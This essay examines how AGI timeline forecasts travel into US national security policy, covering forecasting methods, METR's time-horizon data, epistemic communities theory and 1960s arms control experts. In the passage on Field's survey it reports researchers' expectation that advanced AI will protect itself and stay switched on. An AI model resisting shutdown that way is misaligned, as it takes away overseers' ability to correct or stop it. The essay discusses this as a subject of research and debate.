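# How claims about AGI timelines travel from researcher circles into national security policy

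## What an AGI timeline says and who in government hears it

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive. Since about 2020, many forecasters have moved their timelines from the middle of the century towards the present decade, and national security officials have begun to pay attention. If AGI would shift the balance of military and economic power, its arrival date affects what governments should buy, protect and negotiate now. Most public evidence of how these forecasts reach governments comes from the United States, where the companies with the strongest models are based and where hearings, commissions and published strategies create public records.

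Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the literature on AGI forecasting for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, and found most of it on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms rather than in journals. Their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), is a good guide to the methods. Unusually, language models drafted most of its prose, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

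### What counts as arrival

A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster names the milestone, and forecasters use different ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Researchers who survey their colleagues usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, when machines outperform humans at every task. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring AI against a well-educated adult across ten domains of human cognition, and they gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 57 percent.

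Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters whose work comes up often in Washington's AI debates, uses two other milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. It could arrive before AGI because it only has to do research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it is a higher bar than AGI.

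The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people tend to treat as one: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; customers use it widely; and it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power. The gaps between these events can be long. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Security officials often care most about the capability itself, since a system that helps an attacker can do harm before anyone sells it widely. In RAND's 2024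 exercises on how a government should respond to AGI, participants' advice changed sharply with the definition of AGI they used and how much warning they thought they had.

### A spread of probability

Nobody can name the year with confidence, so a careful forecaster spreads the probability over many years. Here is an invented example.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
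|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 13% | 37% |
| 2030 | 10% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032–2050 | 35% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The mode of this forecast, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50 percent, falls in 2031. The 10th percentile, the date by which the chance reaches 10 percent, falls in 2028, and the 90th percentile falls in 2050. Forecasters often quote these two percentiles together to show how unsure they are. A newspaper could report that this forecaster "predicts AGI in 2028", although the forecaster sees a 76 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

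In forecasts of when AGI will arrive, the mode tends to come earlier than the median, because the distribution cannot extend into the past but has a long tail into the future. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), published by the AI Futures Project. The year in the title was their mode. Their medians were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025 because readers had taken the title as a flat prediction.

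Some forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This assumption matters more to officials than to most readers, because governments are among the few bodies that could order a slowdown.

### Four ways to make a forecast

The most direct way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask experts. Between a 2022 survey of AI researchers and one in 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Large surveys can show how opinion in the field is distributed and how it shifts, but small changes of wording can greatly change the answers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2116 when the question was about full automation of labor. People optimistic about AI may also be more likely to work on it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions and could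 not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. They also noticed, on limited data, a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the year. The 2047 estimate is also dated, since it was made in 2023. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and company leaders slightly too much.

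Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many participants and reward accuracy. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Platforms react faster than surveys, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. But because someone must eventually be able to settle each question, organisers replace "AGI" with a list of checkable tests, which usually makes the target easier and the date earlier. In markets that pay out in money, few people want to lock up their stake for a decade, and a market with little trading is easy to manipulate. Skill on short-term questions may also not carry over to distant ones. According to Todd, superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

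Other forecasters build models from measured trends. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is the classic example. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, projected when developers could afford to train an AI on a comparable scale, and got a median date of about 2050. Analysts who later put newer data into similar models got dates around 2030. Critics can examine every assumption in such a model, but some of the assumptions are very shaky. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and the step from "as much computation as a brain" to "as capable as a person" is a guess. Sarma and colleagues found that no outside team had systematically replicated the influential models or tried to find where they fail. Any extrapolation also assumes that the trend will continue and that a test still measures the same ability after companies start training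 their systems to pass it.

The fourth method is to write a story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again, drawing on trends, war games and expert comments. Later they wrote a second ending. This method turns vague beliefs into concrete claims that events can contradict. But each added detail makes the story less probable while making it easier to picture, and they called theirs "one of many possible futures". Defence planners are used to reading scenarios as possibilities. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues advise them to treat AGI forecasts the same way.

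The same reviewers rate any specific year as weak evidence and the general movement towards earlier dates as strong evidence, partly because that movement appears across independent methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the reviewers also observe, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. For example, a survey respondent, a Metaculus user and a modeller may all be reacting to the same chart.

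### Where forecasts stood in December 2026

In late 2026 that chart was usually one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to an AI model. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. Its 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This does not measure how long the model itself works. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours.

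*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth at the older rate would lead to about 90 hours, while a year at the newer rate would lead to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

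The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. It is less clear whether the trend extends to other kinds of work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important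 Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-derived horizons with OpenAI's and Google's disclosures about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-derived horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps do not refute METR's trend on its own tasks, but they are evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as three days of ordinary office work.

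The forecasts moved most after a different publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers, who had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

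Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

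Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for large-scale catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported that change to a defence readership almost at once in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the trade publication Defense One. None of these November dates is strictly a date for AGI, and each refers to a somewhat different system.

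### Who hears them in Washington

The president makes national security policy with the help of the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense. The council's staff, led by the national security adviser, gathers the departments' views and drafts the memoranda the president uses to direct them. Many of the staff are on loan from other agencies and leave after a year or two. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and had a large part in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set federal policy on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

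The Defense Department, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, turns policy into forces and weapons. It plans its spending about five years ahead, so the date in a forecast matters in practice. AGI in 2028 would arrive during the current plan, while AGI in 2047 would arrive long after it ends. The department's research agency, DARPA, pays for speculative technology, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes the use of AI across the services.

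The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the eighteen organisations of the intelligence community, whose analysts assess what foreign governments and companies can do, including in AI. Under a standing directive, "likely" in a finished assessment means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, but the word has no such fixed meaning when forecasters write on a blog that a milestone will "likely" arrive in 2027. The community's research agency, IARPA, also funded the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters.

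Congress controls federal spending and passes a defence authorisation act every year. The armed services committees draft the act, and separate committees oversee intelligence. Congress also sets up commissions to study a subject and recommend laws. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report in 2021, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports annually. Forecasters sometimes address legislators in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. That subcommittee belongs to the homeland security committee and has no authority over the military budget.

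Think tanks supply all of these bodies with analysis and often with staff. RAND began as an Air Force project in the 1940s; the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are much younger. In September 2026 RAND published a strategy for the transition to superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised its advice as spending money now to keep American options open, because much about the next phase of AI is unknown. Forecasters and former officials already meet in such places. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Cotra, among others, for comments on their review, along with Stefanie Tompkins, a former director of DARPA, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy.

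## Epistemic communities, and whether AI forecasters form one

Knowing officials does not by itself give forecasters influence over their decisions. The epistemic communities framework is one of the best-known theories in political science of how experts gain such influence. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used it to explain how governments decide what they want when a problem is too technical for them to judge alone. The issue's studies covered the ozone layer, whaling, food aid, banking rules and nuclear arms control. If AI forecasters form an epistemic community, the framework gives some idea of when officials will listen to them and what would make their influence last.

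Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, books and chapters from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article. Few identified a community by the beliefs in his definition, and most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy.

### Four things the members share

In Haas's definition, an epistemic community is a network of professionals whom others recognise as competent in some field and who can claim authority over the knowledge that policy in that field needs. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

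- values, which give them a reason to act on the problem;
- causal beliefs, meaning an account, drawn from their own analysis, of what produces the problem and how different policies would change the outcome;
- tests of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for deciding which claims count as knowledge;
- a policy aim, or "common policy enterprise", meaning practices that they direct at particular problems, presumably because they believe people will be better off as a result.

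Members need not be natural scientists, hold formal meetings or work in more than one country. The communities in the 1992 studies were fairly small. A whole profession, such as economics, is usually too broad to qualify, but Haas thought that Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community because they share policy goals and work towards them together.

Dunlop considers the causal beliefs and the tests of validity essential to an epistemic community. If new evidence undermines the members' causal beliefs and they cannot settle the matter among themselves, they are supposed to suspend their advice, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying.

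An epistemic community's shared beliefs do not have to be true. Haas treated knowledge as belief that a group has accepted, and he was studying the influence of experts, not the quality of their advice. Experts can also be right without forming an epistemic community. In fields that use mathematical models, he suggested that people belong to the same community if their models contain the same key variables and link them with the same equations.

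### From uncertainty to a post in government

The process starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot work out, either because it is technical or because the outcome depends on what other governments do. They may follow habit without noticing their ignorance until a crisis or a failed policy exposes it. Experts sometimes provide this shock, when a finding reaches the news and alarms the public and officials. Haas thought uncertainty mattered so much because officials who cannot tell which policy serves their interests do not know who their allies are, and their standing procedures may stop working.

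They then ask for advice, for different reasons. Some want to understand cause and effect, or to learn who would win and lose under each policy. Others have already chosen a policy and want an expert to justify it, or to share the blame if it fails. Even then, Haas argued, the experts may move officials towards goals that the officials did not have when they asked for advice.

If officials accept the advice, they also accept the experts' judgment about which features of the problem matter and which options are unworkable. They then choose from fewer options, and they may change their minds about what their country's interests are.

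An epistemic community's influence lasts when its members gain posts in government, on advisory committees or in regulatory bodies. From there they can draft background papers and brief diplomats after the first alarm has passed. Institutions rarely reconsider their choices without a new crisis. Haas cites a Norwegian ministry that in the 1970s applied its existing safety rules for oil tankers to offshore oil rigs. By the same logic, a community with a place in an institution tends to keep it until a later crisis discredits its advice.

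Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recounts William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's study of trade in services. At first, governments did not discuss services as a kind of trade, and opening those markets looked risky. A group that included academics, lawyers, journalists and officials persuaded them that everyone would benefit, and services entered the negotiations on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Once governments accepted the idea, the group's influence faded.

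### How it differs from other groups

M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same special issue, describes three groups that tried to shape the international rules. Whaling industry managers had money at stake, and environmentalists were committed to a cause. Only the cetologists, the scientists who study whales, based their position on a shared body of knowledge, and Haas counted only them as an epistemic community.

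| Group | What holds it together | Shared account of cause and effect? | Shared policy aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Values, and knowledge tested by common criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group | Material interest or a fixed agenda | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Profession | Training and methods | Largely | No |
| Advocacy coalition | Beliefs about what policy in one field should be | In part | Yes |
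| Campaign network | Ideals | Not necessarily | Yes |

The concept of an advocacy coalition comes from the political scientist Paul Sabatier. Such a coalition can include legislators, officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who hold similar beliefs about a policy and work on it together for years. An epistemic community may be one part of it. Dunlop points out that Sabatier weighed a coalition's beliefs against each other, whereas Haas did not do this for epistemic communities, which makes it harder to say what an epistemic community would give up to gain allies.

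Campaign networks, which Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called transnational advocacy networks, are groups of activists who work across borders for a principle. Cross distinguishes them from epistemic communities, whose members must derive their policy goals from what they know. If officials come to think that the goals came before the analysis, the experts lose their authority. Critics often suspect AI forecasters of working in that order.

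### Objections and replies

James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, doubted that experts prevail by persuading others with their knowledge. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (1992), he described epistemic communities as natural coalitions of "believers" who try to grow into winning coalitions. They get their policies adopted by bargaining, as other political actors do, yet the framework contained practically no theory of bargaining. But he also thought it helped to explain where the parties' interests come from, which his own field took for granted. The two approaches are compatible. Suppose a government refuses to sign a treaty because it puts the burdens at 5 and the benefits at 3. If experts persuade it that the benefits are worth 8, a deal becomes possible, but bargaining still decides how the burdens are shared.

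Haas himself accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly limits how far any network of experts can influence them. He cited John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which agreement among experts was possible only in areas away from the political fight. Ronald Krebs, whose criticisms Cross summarises, argued that leaders consult experts on technical details such as the use of military force but rarely on the basic questions of foreign policy. Cross replies that many communities sit inside governments, where access is easy. This is a fair answer about access, but Krebs's distinction still matters for AGI, because the date of its arrival looks like a technical question, while how a country should respond is a basic question of foreign policy.

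When officials adopt a policy after experts recommend it, that is also weak evidence that the advice caused the decision, because the officials may have wanted the policy all along and picked experts who would agree. Dunlop calls groups picked this way "governmental" epistemic communities. Her example is the committee under Jacques Delors, whose members supplied the technical means to a monetary union that European leaders already wanted. Jacobsen (1995) reviewed Haas's special issue and two books in *Much Ado About Ideas*. He accepted that such studies show how ideas and interests shape each other, but called the bolder thesis, that ideas have a force independent of all interests, "misconceived and unproved".

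Haas had proposed a way to meet this difficulty, though he admitted it was painstaking. The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews, follows what they did, and compares what officials thought before, during and after the community's activity. If the community had influence, countries where it was active should differ from those where it was not. The researcher also asks which outcomes the experts prevented and whether another explanation fits equally well. Cases in which experts spoke against their own interests help too, as when atmospheric scientists employed by companies stuck to their findings about the ozone layer although these ran against their employers' immediate economic needs. But nearly twenty years later, Dunlop reported that scholars still seldom asked what would have happened without the experts. Jacobsen's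 doubt therefore applies to much of the published evidence, although Haas's method could in principle answer it.

The framework also seems to need more agreement than experts usually have. In South Africa, Jeremy Youde found both an epistemic community and a "counter-epistemic community" on AIDS, which understood the disease differently and wanted radically different policies. Adler (1992) likewise found that the arms control community consisted of several factions with common ground against shared rivals. Cross answers that communities should be treated as strong or weak rather than simply present or absent. She proposes judging their strength by how they select and train members, how often and how well members meet, and what professional norms and common culture they share. Agreement can also arrive late. Scientists long disputed whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and governments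 could not agree on international sanitary guidelines until scientists settled the matter in the late 1890s.

The term "epistemic community" can still exclude some groups of experts even if strength is a matter of degree, which might otherwise let almost any group count as a weak community. In a later work, *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) looked at the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre and concluded that neither was an epistemic community, although high-level security experts staffed both.

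### The AI safety community and its forecasters

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that several overlapping groups had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Its members were interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The researchers studied how this community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

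They illustrate the process with an imagined student. She joins a campus group that reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates, chooses a career with AI risk in mind and goes to work on language models at a technology company, where she still reads safety papers posted on the same forums. In Cross's terms this is selection and training, although no university or licensing body controls it. Forecasting gives members a common way to discuss how urgent the problem is. Prize competitions let judges decide which arguments are strongest long before anyone can check the forecasts against events.

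Ahmed and colleagues used a looser definition than Haas's, requiring clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge but not shared causal beliefs or a common policy aim. They also started with people who worry about AI risk and found that forecasting was one of their activities. Many people who forecast AGI are outside that community, such as a machine learning professor who answers a survey or a Metaculus user who forecasts for enjoyment. The four tests therefore give different results for forecasters inside the AI safety community and for forecasters in general.

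### Values

The forecasters inside the community easily meet the criterion of shared values, since they believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that preventing this is worth devoting a career to. Forecasters in general share no such belief, and forecasting platforms do not require one, because participants score well by being accurate, whatever they hope will happen.

It is harder to tell whether the values influence the estimates. People who expect AGI soon have a reason to worry about it, and people who worry about it have a reason to spend years forecasting it, so worry and short timelines would go together in this group even if nobody's judgement were biased. If worry inflated the forecasts, recent progress should have fallen short of what these forecasters expected, but in 2026 it outran the expectations of both Cotra and the AI Futures Project. This evidence covers only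 progress over months, so it does not rule out a bias in the long-range forecasts, which cannot yet be checked against results.

### Causal beliefs

Most forecasters who expect AGI soon give similar accounts of how it will arrive. They expect more computation and better algorithms to keep making models more capable, using methods much like today's, and they expect capable models to then speed up AI research itself. Many in the safety community add that such systems may develop drives their makers did not intend.

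A small survey suggests that the wider profession does not share this account. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are below, with each group's average rating and the share of all respondents who agreed.

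| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
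| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to protect themselves, and thought researchers should be worried. The second group knew more AI safety concepts. Among all respondents, 63 percent knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

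The split is real, but respondents do not divide neatly into two world views. The belief network that shows the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, so many people in the "tool" cluster must have agreed too. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and nine in ten people who received the survey did not answer it. Respondents were asked when humanity should build AGI, not when it will arrive. Field also warned that answers to such surveys go out of date quickly, and two years of rapid progress may have changed many minds about existing methods.

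Even so, the second statement in the table matters for forecasting, because anybody who extends a trend in today's AI to reach a date for AGI assumes that today's methods can get there. Most of the researchers who answered did not agree. The forecasters who expect AGI soon are therefore like the Keynesians in Haas's example, one school within a divided profession. Officials who take them to speak for the whole profession overestimate how many of its members agree with the forecast.

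Haas's test, which compares models, gives mixed results within the school. Cotra's 2020 model centres on the brain's computation, the AI Futures Project's recent model on how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's trend on the length of tasks AI can complete. On a strict reading of the test, their makers are not one community because the models use different variables. But they increasingly use the same evidence. For example, the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate in its November 2026 revision.

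### Can an event without precedent have a test of validity?

AGI has never arrived before, so nobody can check a method of forecasting it against earlier arrivals. Whether it arrives by a given date would also be weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 60 percent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the second forecaster by 60 to 30, or two to one. If it does not, the result favours the first by 70 to 40, or 1.75 to one. Reaching odds of a hundred to one about which of them forecasts better would take about 25 independent questions on which they differed this much, and AGI's arrival is only one such question.

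Whether this disqualifies forecasters depends on which theory of epistemic communities one holds. Ernst Haas, Peter's father, expected members to believe in reality tests that came from outside the community. Peter Haas was more sceptical that universal tests exist and required only that members agree among themselves on how to weigh evidence. In a footnote he observed that outsiders may accept that a group has such criteria without being able to identify or apply them. By Peter Haas's standard, then, forecasters need a common procedure for weighing evidence, but they don't have to wait for AGI to test their forecasts. His special issue included experts on nuclear strategy, who had also never seen a war between two nuclear powers.

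The forecasters have parts of such a procedure. They put numbers on their beliefs, score short-term forecasts once the answers are known, and compare old forecasts with events. They count a measurement against a model if the model had given it a low probability. The AI Futures Project did this in November 2026, when it accepted a speed-up that its model had given a chance of under 4 percent. Such an outcome would favour a rival model that had given it 50 percent by more than twelve to one, which is much stronger evidence than the arrival of AGI would provide in the example above.

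The measurement was the weak point because Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from seeing much of the evidence for METR's estimate. An internal test changed the forecast, and outsiders could see that a test had been run but could not repeat it. Peter Haas describes this situation in his footnote.

Forecasters also only partly agree on the tests. They disagree about whether success on benchmarks is good evidence of ability to do ordinary work, as the dispute over METR's time horizons shows. They have no agreed way to judge scenarios such as *AI 2027*, other than waiting to see what happens.

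Haas also wrote that officials need an epistemic community to tell them how physical or social processes work, how they affect one another, and what is likely to follow from a given action, rather than to guess at "the probability of discrete events occurring". A 50 percent chance of AGI by 2031 is a guess of that sort, whereas an account of how automated research feeds back into progress, or of how a two-year delay in chip supply would affect it, is the kind of knowledge he had in mind. Forecasters produce both, but the second gives them a much stronger claim to be an epistemic community.

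### A common policy aim

Members of the AI safety community share the general goal of developing advanced AI while reducing its gravest risks, and Ahmed and colleagues describe how they turn moral commitments into technical proposals and policy advice. Members agree less on the most important specific question, which is whether and how soon humanity should build AGI. Field asked respondents to choose between never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", industry researchers were more divided, and there was little consensus within or between the groups.

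People who expect AGI in 2028 may still disagree about whether governments should slow it down, build it first or only prepare for it. Haas's definition requires common practices aimed at common problems, not an identical programme from each member. Testing models for dangerous abilities or advising officials on risk would count. Adler found that arms control experts could form a community despite their factions, so the safety community's disagreements over speed do not disqualify it. Forecasters in general, by contrast, share no aim beyond being right.

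### One weak community and its rivals

AI forecasters as a whole do not form an epistemic community. They share a subject and some methods, which makes them more like an emerging profession. Forecasters within the AI safety community, however, form a weak epistemic community. They share values, hold similar causal beliefs and have a loose policy aim. Their tests of validity work well for forecasts of progress over months but poorly for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

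The picture is similar on Cross's four measures. The community has a strong culture and clear professional norms, including admitting errors in public, as Cotra did in the title of an article. Its members are in constant contact, but much of it is online, and Cross gives more weight to meeting face to face. The community is weakest on selection, because no qualification identifies an AGI forecaster, and Haas's definition requires other people to recognise the members' expertise. The old predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined give outsiders little reason to do so.

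Haas noted that the close ties in a strong culture give members moral support for beliefs that society may regard as marginal, and discourage them from recanting. He meant this to explain why communities last, but it also means that ten members who agree on a date provide less evidence than ten strangers who agree.

The community has at least one organised rival, researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause and have documented many of them. The two camps compete for officials' attention more than they dispute dates, though people often present them as opponents. Members of the "tool" cluster in Field's survey share an attitude within a profession and disagree with the forecasters about the facts, but nothing in the survey suggests that they organise, meet or pursue a policy together.

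This imbalance may affect the forecasters' influence more than the strength of their evidence does. Cross lists conditions under which scholars have found epistemic communities persuasive, and one is that competing networks are less cohesive or less certain of their aims. By that reasoning, a small school of forecasters could carry more weight in Washington than its standing among AI researchers would justify, because the researchers who doubt it have no reason to go there. Another condition works against the forecasters. Experts persuade more easily about natural systems than about social ones, and the date of AGI depends on investment and company strategy as well as on engineering.

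The community also does not own the knowledge it uses. Demortain (2017), writing about international organisations, argues that expert knowledge is spread across bureaucracies and competing actors and does not belong to any one epistemic community. AI companies hold much of the best evidence about how quickly their models are improving, and they decide which outsiders can see it. Anthropic, itself a subject of the forecasts, also controlled what other forecasters could learn from METR's report by redacting it.

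## How arms control experts won influence, 1958–1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence bases each. Both governments thereby agreed to leave most of their cities open to nuclear attack. For more than a decade, a circle of American scientists, economists and strategists had argued that limits like these would make war less likely. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* made their success the standard case of an epistemic community shaping national security policy.

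Adler described the rise of arms control as an evolutionary process in which experts produced a new theory, American politicians selected it from the ideas available, it spread to the Soviet Union, and it persisted in treaties and institutions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### Why a defence could make war more likely

The theory started from deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects unbearable retaliation. In *Strange Stability* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces the word to nineteenth-century criminology and finds that lawyers brought it into nuclear policy. Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the criminal division of the Justice Department, used it in a 1951 debate. By 1955 it was the central term of American security studies. The political scientist William Kaufmann called deterrence "a special kind of forecast",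 because it depends on the consequences the attacker expects.

A threat to retaliate works only if enough weapons survive the first blow. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases and, later, American missiles. In his history of the nuclear strategists, Fred Kaplan wrote that vulnerability became RAND's "virtual obsession". This worry led to the idea of stable deterrence, in which neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. The experts wanted both sides to protect their missiles in hardened silos and submarines. By this reasoning, the United States was safer when Soviet missiles were hard to destroy.

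Even more strangely, they concluded that missile defence could encourage a first strike. In an invented example, countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and whichever strikes first destroys 900 of the other's. A can also shoot down 100 incoming missiles. If B strikes first, A's defence barely helps, because 900 missiles get through. If A strikes first, B has only 100 missiles left and A can stop them all. In a crisis, A therefore has a strong reason to attack, and B, knowing this, has a reason to attack before A does.

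B could remove the temptation by protecting its missiles. If 600 survived, 500 would still reach A. B could also build more missiles, but if A could still destroy nine in ten, B would need 2,000 to land the 100 it could have landed before A built its defence. A would then want a bigger defence. The experts therefore expected missile defence to speed up the arms race as well as make crises more dangerous.

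Many senior officers thought the theory odd. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, explained that the theory seemed to imply the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, or defend its own cities even if it could.

### The circle that developed the theory

Many of the scientists had worked in the wartime weapons laboratories and then in the "summer studies" that the armed services commissioned from universities. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, reported to President Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. Two years later Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, directed the staff of the Gaither Committee, best known for helping to start the "missile gap" scare. The work convinced Wiesner that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a nuclear war. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower formed the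 President's Science Advisory Committee, whose eighteen members included Killian, Wiesner and the physicists Hans Bethe and Herbert York. Its members were therefore advising the president before anyone had written the main books on arms control.

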